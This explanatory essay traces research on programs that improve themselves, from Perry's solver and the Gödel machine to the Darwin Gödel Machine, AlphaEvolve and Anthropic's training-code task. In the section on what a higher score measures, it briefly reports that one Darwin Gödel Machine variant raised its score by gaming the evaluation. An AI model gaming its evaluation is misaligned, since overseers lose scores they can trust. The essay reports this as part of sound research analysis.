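| 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.65 |

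A program can keep improving with a gain below 1. In the last row, the program is 61% smarter after five rounds, but each further improvement is likely to take longer. Finney accepted that progress might continue in such a case, though he expected it to be "slow and tedious". Perry gave his program a fixed amount of time, so such a slowdown would have looked like a complete stop.

Finney also saw no reason for the gain to stay constant. A program might have a gain of 2 until it reached human level, then enter a range where the gain was 0.3. An explosion requires the gain to stay above 1 throughout, or at least not to fall far below 1 for a long stretch.

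The measure is hard to apply because it needs a scale on which "50% smarter" has a definite meaning. Perry's IQ scores ran from 0 to 1, so a solver that already scored 0.8 could never become 50% smarter. Suppose a change raises the solver's score from 0.8 to 0.9 and makes it 25% more complicated. The score has risen by 12.5%, for a gain of 0.5. But its shortfall from a perfect score has halved, from 0.2 to 0.1, so the solver could equally be called 100% smarter, for a gain of 4. Whether the change meets Finney's threshold therefore depends on the scale.

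Finney had seen part of this problem a year earlier, when he asked what a self-improving machine was supposed to get better at. He pointed out that machines too smart for IQ tests would have to write new tests for minds more intelligent than their own. He suggested looking for a machine that could solve in a day what took him a week, but that would measure only speed.

Complexity has no obvious scale either. A program can double in length and become easier to understand if the extra lines divide it into clearly labelled parts. The returns parameter that economists use avoids both difficulties by comparing software efficiency with research effort, which are easier to measure.

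Finney also assumed that a smarter program is a more complicated one. Yampolskiy made the same assumption when he called it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". But some improvements make a program simpler. If a program deletes a useless heuristic and becomes 10% smarter and 5% less complicated, its gain is −2, a terrible score even though the change is ideal. If the program's complexity doesn't change, the gain is undefined.

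The assumption has some mathematical support in the long run. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* defines the complexity of a sequence of symbols as, roughly, the length of the shortest program that can produce it. It proves that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be very complex, even with unlimited computing and data. This limits how much general ability a simple program can have.

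This falls short of what Finney needs. The same paper shows that a program can predict some sequences far more complex than itself, so an individual improvement need not add complexity. Length also doesn't measure difficulty. A list of a million random phone numbers is very complex by this definition, but anyone can understand what it is and add another number.

It is also unclear whether Perry's program became more complicated. He wrote that each new version had a different mix of heuristics, which could have been simpler than the old one. Finney's measure describes a way that self-improvement could fail, but Perry's article doesn't show that his program failed this way.

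### A limited stock of heuristics

Yudkowsky thought Finney's explanations were far too general for what was probably a simple program. He explained Perry's result the same way he explained EURISKO's stall. Perry's program had a limited set of heuristics, which applied to a limited set of problems and could make only so many improvements. Once it had made them, the new heuristics might work faster, but they couldn't find new kinds of improvement.

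Suppose a solver can use any combination of ten heuristics, which allows 1,024 different solvers. A perfect search would find the best combination and then stop. The solver would not be stuck at a merely local optimum, because no better combination would exist, and it need not have become any harder to understand. This explanation fits Perry's description well and needs no assumptions about intelligence in general.

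Yudkowsky also thought that the program was too similar to the thing it was improving, and that both were too simple. In his own design for a seed AI, the whole mind would work on one module at a time, and each module would operate very differently from the mind. He doubted that faster hardware would have helped Perry. He argued that extra speed had made Deep Blue play a different kind of chess, but would only have given Perry's program the same results sooner. However, Yudkowsky was relying on Finney's short summary, and Perry said only that the program had stopped improving in the time allowed.

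Perry could have tested these explanations. If the program had used up its heuristics, adding new ones by hand should have restarted its progress. If it was at a local optimum, starting from a different solver might have led to a different final score. If improvements had only become harder to find, a much longer run should have produced a few more.

### Whether a mind can inspect itself

Joseph Sterlynne, another member of the list, raised a different difficulty by asking what guarantee there was that a mind of human complexity could perceive all of itself. Many on the list expected that a human mind copied onto a computer could make any change it liked to itself, because all of it would be available as code.

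Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't need to, because a mind can look at one part, change it and move on to the next. He said EURISKO had worked this way, with general heuristics modifying one heuristic at a time, and he thought this was why it had kept going longer than any other program.

Sterlynne replied that people can't look into even a small part of their long-term memory or unconscious thinking at will. He wondered whether this was an accident of evolution or a consequence of how minds have to work. If it is an accident, it need not apply to a program, which can read any of its code that its designers let it read. But the program may not know what else depends on the code it reads. When EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ, it changed only one small part at a time, and most of the changes caused bugs because other code relied on the old behaviour.

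Working on one part at a time is therefore a good approach to optimisation if the parts are fairly independent. It is less suited to redesign, because a new architecture changes how the parts fit together, which a program can't determine by examining a single part.

On 8 September, one contributor went further and argued that a program limited to changing one module at a time has fewer options for getting past a barrier. He thought a person with an IQ of 50 could not improve a program like themselves at all, and he questioned whether a person of normal intelligence could turn a human-level AI into a superhuman one. Even if someone did, he argued, there would be no way to know whether an AI twice as intelligent as a human could see how to build one three times as intelligent. He called the belief that self-improvement leads to a vastly powerful AI "an article of faith unsupported by facts".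 The evidence for permanent barriers was hardly better in 1999, since it came largely from a few small programs whose failures nobody had fully explained.

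## The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine: accepting a rewrite by proof or by test

A program that rewrites itself needs a way to decide which rewrites to keep. Perry's program used a score on test problems, and EURISKO used worth scores that its own heuristics could change. A bad decision can also make later rewrites worse, because the program uses the version it kept to look for the next improvement.

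The program can either prove in advance that a rewrite is better, or try it and measure the result. Requiring proof would have stopped EURISKO from replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code, while a short test might have let the change through. But a program can test a change without understanding why it works, whereas a proof requires a precise description of everything the change affects.

The Gödel machine, which dates from 2003, accepts a rewrite only with a proof, and nobody has built a full version. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 tests its rewrites instead, and its programmers have run it many times.

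### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two parts that run side by side. One does ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the rules of probability. Another axiom defines utility, which is what the machine is trying to maximise. Typically this is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

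Utility = expected value of (reward now + reward at the next step + ... + reward at the last step)

The search for a rewrite goes as follows:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would change some or all of the machine's code.
2. It tries to prove from the axioms that running *switchprog* now would give higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may replace the searcher too.
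4. If it doesn't, the searcher moves on to other candidates and other proofs.

The proof only has to show which choice is better; it doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to carry out. It may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worthwhile, whatever rewards the machine later collects.

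Schmidhuber also proved that the machine can't get stuck at a local optimum in the usual way, because it compares each rewrite with leaving the code as it is, which includes everything the searcher might find later. Suppose a rewrite would double the machine's speed but delete the searcher, which would otherwise have found a tenfold speed-up an hour later. If the machine has years left to run, waiting has the higher utility, so the machine can't prove from sound axioms that it should make the rewrite.

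In theory, this answers Finney's worry about local optima, but the guarantee covers only what can be proved from the axioms. The machine may never adopt an excellent rewrite because it has no proof that the rewrite would help.

The same rule applies to the machine's goals. It can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

### Why nobody has built a full version

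The search for proofs would be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's first searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, and spends more time on the shorter ones. He showed that its running time is at most proportional to the time the best of these programs would need on its own, but the multiplier grows exponentially with the length of that program. If the best program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 possibilities, the multiplier is about 10^34. This is the combinatorial explosion that Sandberg had raised with Yudkowsky.

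Schmidhuber expected the machine to remove much of this delay by rewriting its searcher. But the machine has to find its first useful proof with the slow searcher.

Some proofs would be short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever over and over, but its initial program begins with a very long set-up phase. A simple set of axioms is enough to prove that it should stop setting up and press the lever. Realistic problems are harder because nobody has a complete set of axioms for them.

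Gödel's incompleteness theorem imposes another limit, because any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Schmidhuber argued that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, people can't do much about it either. This is not very convincing, since engineers regularly adopt changes that work when they try them, even if they can't prove the changes are better.

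Proofs about the outside world also depend on assumptions about how likely different environments are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that these assumptions are arbitrary, which would make such proofs no more reliable than statistical estimates. The objection is weaker for proofs about the code itself, such as a proof that two routines always return the same answer. Schmidhuber also allowed for a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with a stated probability.

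Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, was trying to build a Gödel machine in 2013. He told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, that he had solved the problem of letting a program inspect and change itself while it runs (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, 2013). His system, Sleight, gave the program about 50 million opportunities per second to do so.

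He was still working on how to give the program a formal description of its own operation. He also wanted to find out how well existing theorem provers could handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself. He was not optimistic that someone could write an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait for the results. He thought people might have to raise an AI more like a child, with regular tests and corrections.

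### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Steunebrink mentioned another hurdle, which comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff had drawn attention to the problem in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. The mathematician Nik Weaver explained it in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), using the example of a machine that builds an assistant.

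Suppose the machine may install a rewrite once it has proved the statement "this rewrite never returns a wrong answer". To save time, it builds an assistant that searches for a proof using the same axioms and rules of logic, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine can prove that its assistant reasons correctly from the axioms, so it can prove that the statement is provable, but it still can't conclude that the statement is true.

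To reach that conclusion, the machine would need to prove that if its axioms prove the statement, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove this only for statements it can already prove. The machine therefore can't rely on the assistant's report and has to check the whole proof line by line.

For example, suppose the machine could prove "if my axioms prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since it can also prove that 0 does not equal 1, it could conclude that its axioms never prove that 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do.

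With an assistant, this is mainly a nuisance. A successor is harder to deal with because its proofs don't exist yet, so the machine can't check them. Suppose a Gödel machine could replace its searcher with a new design that makes only rewrites it has proved useful. To conclude from this that the rewrites will be useful, the machine must assume that whatever the new searcher proves is true, and Löb's theorem blocks that step.

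A program can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is sound. For example, a program might have some basic axioms and ten extra layers, each asserting that everything below it is trustworthy. It can approve a successor with nine layers, which can approve one with eight. After ten rewrites, no layers are left. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure to establish trust the Löbian obstacle.

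The obstacle may matter less for optimisation than for redesign. If a rewrite makes the searcher produce exactly the same proofs in half the time, the machine might be able to show that this is an improvement without first showing that the proofs are sound. It can't make the same comparison with a searcher that reasons differently.

Weaver considered a simple repair, letting the machine act when it has proved that a statement is provable. This solves the problem of the assistant but leaves others. For example, the machine might prove that, for every number n, it can prove that its nth future rewrite is harmless. It still might not be able to prove that all its future rewrites are harmless.

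Weaver's own solution introduces a weaker notion than truth, called assertibility. His system can prove that each of its theorems is assertible, and its designers can allow it to act on assertible statements. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the usual rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief.

These proposals suggest that the obstacle could be overcome. Even then, the search would be slow and the axioms would be missing, which are probably the larger reasons why nobody has a working Gödel machine.

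### From proofs to scores

Later programmers gave up on proof and ran the new code to see how well it did. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces this approach through several systems built on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. These systems include the Self-Taught Optimizer and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms by running each candidate. Another program, Gödel Agent, changes its own code while running, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

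The Self-Taught Optimizer is now mainly of historical interest because it rewrote only a small program for improving other programs. The next step was to let a complete coding program rewrite itself.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system (DGM) that starts with one coding agent, a program that can read, write and run code to carry out a task. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools and a working procedure. The first scaffold was deliberately crude, with a tool for running commands and an editor that could change a file only by overwriting all of it.

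The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. It then repeats the following loop:

1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code and a record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement.
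3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it moves on to a larger set.
5. **Update the archive.** The DGM keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent depends on a weight:

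Weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves 20% and has no offspring gets 0.047, so the DGM is almost as likely to choose it. This weighting is meant to help the DGM avoid local optima by letting it go back to a mediocre agent and develop it in a different direction, whereas Perry had to start each round from the latest improved solver.

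The agent can rewrite its whole scaffold, including its tools, its instructions to the language model and the order of its steps. The language model itself stays frozen, so the DGM improves only how that model is used. The procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive is also fixed, as are the tests and the instructions that o1 uses to find weaknesses.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between using resources and experience better, which a self-modifying program may do, and becoming able to solve problems that those resources could never solve. The same distinction applies to a Gödel machine, because its proof searcher is a program running on the resources it has.

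### Scores before and after

Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM on two sets of coding tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python software projects, and each solution must pass the project's tests. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. On each set, the DGM created 80 new agents.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The smaller gain on the full set is more trustworthy, because choosing the best of many agents on only 50 tasks favours agents that happened to do well on them. The SWE-bench score has a similar weakness, since it comes from 200 tasks that the DGM also used to rank its agents.

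Many of the changes were sensible but ordinary. The agents gained an editor that could show particular lines and replace a piece of text. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best one. A human-designed, openly available agent using the same language model scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, so the DGM had roughly caught up with what engineers had already built. On Polyglot, however, it did much better than Aider, a popular coding agent that people had developed for over a year.

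Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

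The third row is the most important for recursive self-improvement. There, the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents never helped to create others. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points that the full DGM gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. About 60% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on better agents being better at modifying code. The other 40% is some evidence that the self-improvement loop worked as intended. In the full DGM, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the changes.

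The archive made even more difference. Without it, one bad change handicapped every later agent, and the system made almost no progress. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents, so a program that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

The size of each effect in these comparisons is somewhat uncertain. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues gave no such figures for the other versions. The budgets also differed. One run of the full DGM on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. The cheaper versions might have narrowed the gap with another $12,000 each.

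When the original agent made every change, progress came early and then quickly tapered off. Zhang and colleagues described the full DGM's progress as continuous but left open whether it would have continued beyond 80 agents. They thought further progress would need better reasoning from the language model and more efficient use of computing.

Testing probably took up most of the budget. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so testing those 41 on 60 tasks each would have cost roughly $14,000. The run took two weeks with two agents in progress at a time, or about eight hours per agent. Testing avoids the impossible search for a proof, but it is expensive and must be repeated for every rewrite.

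### What a higher score measures

The DGM relies on the assumptions that an agent with a higher score is better at coding and that a better coder is better at improving itself, though either can be wrong. The model that looked for weaknesses had access to the private tests for the tasks, so it might have passed the answers on to the agents. Zhang and colleagues examined the records and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions. In another experiment, however, one variant raised its score by gaming the evaluation.

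The tests were also less reliable than they seemed in 2025. Zhang and colleagues had chosen SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

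These faults don't easily explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests. But they make 50% a poor estimate of how often the agent would succeed on real work. They also matter more when a program uses the scores to decide which versions of itself to keep, since it may keep a change that only helps it pass a faulty test.

Performance on other tasks is a better guide to whether the improvements were real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. The gain was smaller in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent. In another run, mainly on Python exercises, the DGM produced an agent that also did much better than the starting agent in other programming languages.

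The DGM developed its SWE-bench scaffold using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scaffold also substantially improved the scores of two other language models, though by different amounts. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% with the original scaffold to 59.5% with the improved one. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%.

The tests on Polyglot had used o3-mini, and the improved scaffold barely helped other models there. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of just over one percentage point are weak support. The stronger models may not have needed the help that the scaffold gave o3-mini.

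The DGM's scores also depend on its underlying model, which it can't change and others have to improve. On Polyglot, generating 80 new agents raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% in the original, crude scaffold. On SWE-bench, by contrast, a newer model made almost no difference until the scaffold improved too. A self-improving scaffold can therefore help as much as a better model on some tasks.

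### Choosing agents by their descendants

Perry had assumed that a better solver would be a better improver, and the DGM relies on the same assumption about coding agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent can score well on coding tasks and still produce poor successors.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks but its descendants average 42%, while another solves 45% and its descendants average 55%. A search based on the agents' own scores would favour the first. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second, because its line seems more likely to lead to further improvements. This is closer to how a Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite, since Schmidhuber's proof also has to take later rewrites into account. However, a new agent has no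 descendants, so the system has to create and test some before it can judge the agent by them.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* addresses a different weakness of overall scores, that they don't show which change helped. It compares several agents' attempts at the same task, as well as results across tasks and family lines, and uses the differences to decide which features later agents should inherit. Another successor in the survey, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a problem, so it can adapt to one task without first producing a new generation.

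### Making the improvement procedure editable

People wrote the DGM's instructions for finding weaknesses, and the agents could not change them. The instructions were also specific to coding. If the task were writing poetry, getting better at it would not make an agent better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. The hyperagent can therefore change how it searches for improvements, which the DGM could do only indirectly. The language model and the scoring were still fixed, and the method of choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments.

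On coding, this brought no obvious advantage. The hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot set, similar to the gain that the original DGM had made with instructions written for coding. The difference was clearer on two other kinds of task. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, which are scoring rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score from five runs, on tasks that the agents had not seen during development:

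| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by people for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The hyperagents scored slightly higher than a DGM that people had adapted to each task, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the robot task, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward during development, then had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, while the adapted DGM often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

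The jump from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review is less impressive than it looks. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and the language model may already have been able to judge papers fairly well. If half the papers were accepted, an agent that learned the format and then guessed at random would score about 0.5. An existing reviewing program designed by people scored 0.630.

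Zhang and colleagues then ran the kind of comparison missing from Perry's work. They took meta agents from the paper and robot runs and gave them the new job of producing better graders of solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent could create up to 50 new task agents but could not change itself. Its score was the improvement from the starting task agent to the best new one.

The original meta agent's median improvement was zero. Meta agents from the adapted DGM also achieved little, but those from the hyperagent runs produced substantial gains. When Zhang and colleagues separated the two parts, nearly all the benefit came from the improved meta agent, which had developed general methods such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking which changes had worked.

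This is more direct evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising coding score, because it measures the ability to make improvements on an unfamiliar task. But the starting grader scored zero because of its answer format. A meta agent that had already learned to fix this would have a large advantage, even if it was only modestly better at everything else. The test would be fairer if the starting grader could already answer in the right format.

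The hyperagents could also build on improvements from an earlier run when they continued on a new task. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that this doesn't establish self-accelerating improvement, since they used frozen models and a limited set of tasks. In terms of Yudkowsky's 1998 model, the experiments show that one round of gains can help with the next, but not whether k is above 1. To estimate k, researchers would have to give a long series of meta agents the same job and budget, and see whether the gains from one to the next grow or shrink.

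Even a series of growing gains might end once the hyperagents have improved all the parts they can edit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that these systems mostly change the agent's own procedure, which leaves open whether the program could also improve the wider software that runs it. The language model is an even larger part that stays fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a later DGM might rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left this out because training is so expensive.

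## AI that speeds up the code used to train and run AI

Some systems improve the code that trains or runs a language model, usually one routine at a time, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold. They are the closest modern counterpart to the first round of Brown's scenario, in which a program optimises each of its abilities separately. Their gains are easier to measure than "50% smarter", because a routine that takes half as long is twice as fast.

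### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve looks for better versions of a program that someone has already written, using Google's Gemini language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and gives it a score.
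2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with some earlier programs and their scores.
3. The model proposes a change. A fast version of Gemini supplies most of the ideas, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. Easy tests come first, so that AlphaEvolve spends little time on bad versions.
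5. The program and its score go into the database, which favours high scores but also keeps a variety of programs, for the same reason that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive.

Later changes build on earlier ones. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program every time, the results were clearly worse. AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, took 15 changes to a search program. Nobody had improved on 49 in this setting for 56 years, so the method can find things that people have missed.

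AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluator, just as EURISKO could not edit the code that Lenat protected, so only an engineer can correct the evaluator if it measures the wrong thing. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems that a computer can score, which Novikov and colleagues consider its main limitation.

### A faster kernel in Gemini's training

A kernel is a small routine that a program runs over and over. One of the kernels in Gemini's training multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles and working on one tile at a time. The best tile size depends on the matrices' shape and the chip's details, and a poor choice leaves the chip idle until data arrives. Engineers had written a rule to choose the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one.

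Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real uses of the kernel. AlphaEvolve timed its candidate rules on half of the shapes, and the researchers kept the other half to test the best one. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google put the new rule into use.

Letting a program rewrite this rule was relatively safe because the rule affects how the kernel divides up the multiplication, not the mathematics it performs. A bad rule would slow the kernel down, but the results would still be correct. The change therefore needed neither a Gödel machine's proof nor a large set of correctness tests.

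AlphaEvolve had less protection against errors when it edited the low-level code for FlashAttention, a method for one of a language model's central calculations. It made this code 32% faster for one important model. A program compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

### Amdahl's law

The difference between 23% and 1% follows from Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose one part of a job takes up a share p of the total time, and someone makes that part s times as fast. Then:

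Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The term (1 − p) is the time spent on the rest of the job, which is unchanged, and p / s is the time the improved part now takes.

If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it needs 1 / 1.23, or 81.3%, of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. For that to save 1% of the whole training run, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of it. (If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was 4.3%.)

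The law also puts a ceiling on what anyone can gain from one part. If the kernel took no time at all, training would still be only about 5% shorter. The table shows what would happen if AlphaEvolve could keep making the kernel 23% faster:

| Round | Kernel's time, as a share of the original training time | Saved in this round |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 5.35% | – |
| First | 4.35% | 1.00% |
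| Second | 3.54% | 0.81% |
| Third | 2.87% | 0.66% |

The returns diminish because each round speeds up the kernel by the same proportion, which saves less time as the kernel's running time gets shorter. Improvements have not become harder to find.

Brown's program would avoid this ceiling by improving all its modules. If it had 20 modules that each took 5% of its time, and made them all 23% faster, the whole program would be 23% faster. But if it made 19 of them ten times as fast and couldn't improve the last, the program would be only 6.9 times as fast, and the unimproved module would take up more than a third of its time. Brown argued similarly in 1998 that the ability hardest to improve would hold back the others.

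A small gain that applies everywhere can matter as much as a large gain in one kernel. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, where a machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide. Because that figure is a share of all Google's computing, Amdahl's law doesn't reduce it.

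### How much of the gain feeds back

Gemini proposed the changes to the kernel, and the faster kernel helps train later versions of Gemini. This is a real but weak feedback loop. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that the feedback takes months.

Suppose Google trains a new Gemini every six months and AlphaEvolve cuts the training time by 1% each time. Halving the training time would take 69 rounds, or more than 34 years. The loop would speed up only if each new Gemini found noticeably larger savings than the last, but a 1% saving in training time is unlikely to make the next model much better at finding them.

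The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the faster code itself. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve did in days what would have taken engineers several months, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineers' time as weeks. Engineers who can improve a kernel in days can work on many more kernels, including those that were never worth months of effort.

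Meta reports similar results in *KernelEvolve* (2025). Its system made production kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours. In one case, the gain came from fusing a matrix multiplication with the step that follows it, so that the intermediate results could stay in the chip's fast memory. *KernelEvolve* acknowledges that a human expert might have had the same idea. The system's advantage was in the long trial and error needed to find tile sizes that made the fusion worthwhile.

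People also still help these systems when they stop making progress. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), agents wrote kernels for a contest while people set the goal, the tests and the rules for accepting a change. When progress stalled, people switched between GPT and Claude models, had the agents work on a different part of the implementation, or had several agents debate the problem. Without that help, the agents would probably have stayed stuck.

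### Anthropic's training-code task

AlphaEvolve's 23% is far smaller than a figure that Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. If the original code took an hour, these versions would take:

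| Version | Speed-up | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 3 | 20 minutes |
| Skilled human, after 4 to 8 hours | About 4 | 15 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 52 | 1 minute 9 seconds |

Mythos Preview's speedup is 17 times Opus 4's, but it saves only about one and a half times as many minutes. Finney's measure of intelligence gain had the same weakness, since the size of the improvement depends on the scale. On either scale, the newer model did better than the older one on the same code, and better than a person does in a working day. Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could reach in a week.

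A speed-up this large is possible only if the original code is very inefficient. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve started from a rule that experts had already refined, so its 23% speed-up may have been harder to achieve.

A 52-fold speed-up of training code, even if real, would make a laboratory much less than 52 times as fast. Suppose researchers spend 20% of a project waiting for training runs, and the rest deciding what to try, writing code and interpreting results. By Amdahl's law, making the runs 3 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1.15. Making them 52 times as fast raises this only to 1.24, and the limit is 1.25 however fast the runs become. Anthropic has seen this effect with Claude, which now writes code so quickly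 that people's ability to review it has become a new bottleneck. Measures of a laboratory's overall pace therefore have to include these other steps.

The task also doesn't test recursive self-improvement, because Mythos Preview did not become better than Opus 4 by speeding up this code. Anthropic's staff trained it after Opus 4, with more and more help from Claude, and then gave it the same exercise. The results show how much better the models have become at optimising code, but not how much of that improvement came from earlier optimisation.

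### Karpathy's autoresearch

Anthropic published only the totals, but an open experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives a better idea of how many attempts an improvement takes. In March 2026 he released autoresearch, which lets a coding agent experiment without supervision on the training of a small language model.

The agent is deliberately limited to editing one file, which contains the model and its training procedure (techntrek, 2026). It can't install software or change the data or the test. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes, and the agent keeps the change if the model then predicts unseen text better. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

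VibeCodeHQ gives the numbers for two of Karpathy's runs, and Fortune (2026) those for his longest:

| Run | Changes tried | Changes kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor, 8-layer model | 83 | 15 | 18% |
| Eight processors | 276 | 29 | 11% |
| Two days, 12-layer model | About 700 | About 20 | 3% |

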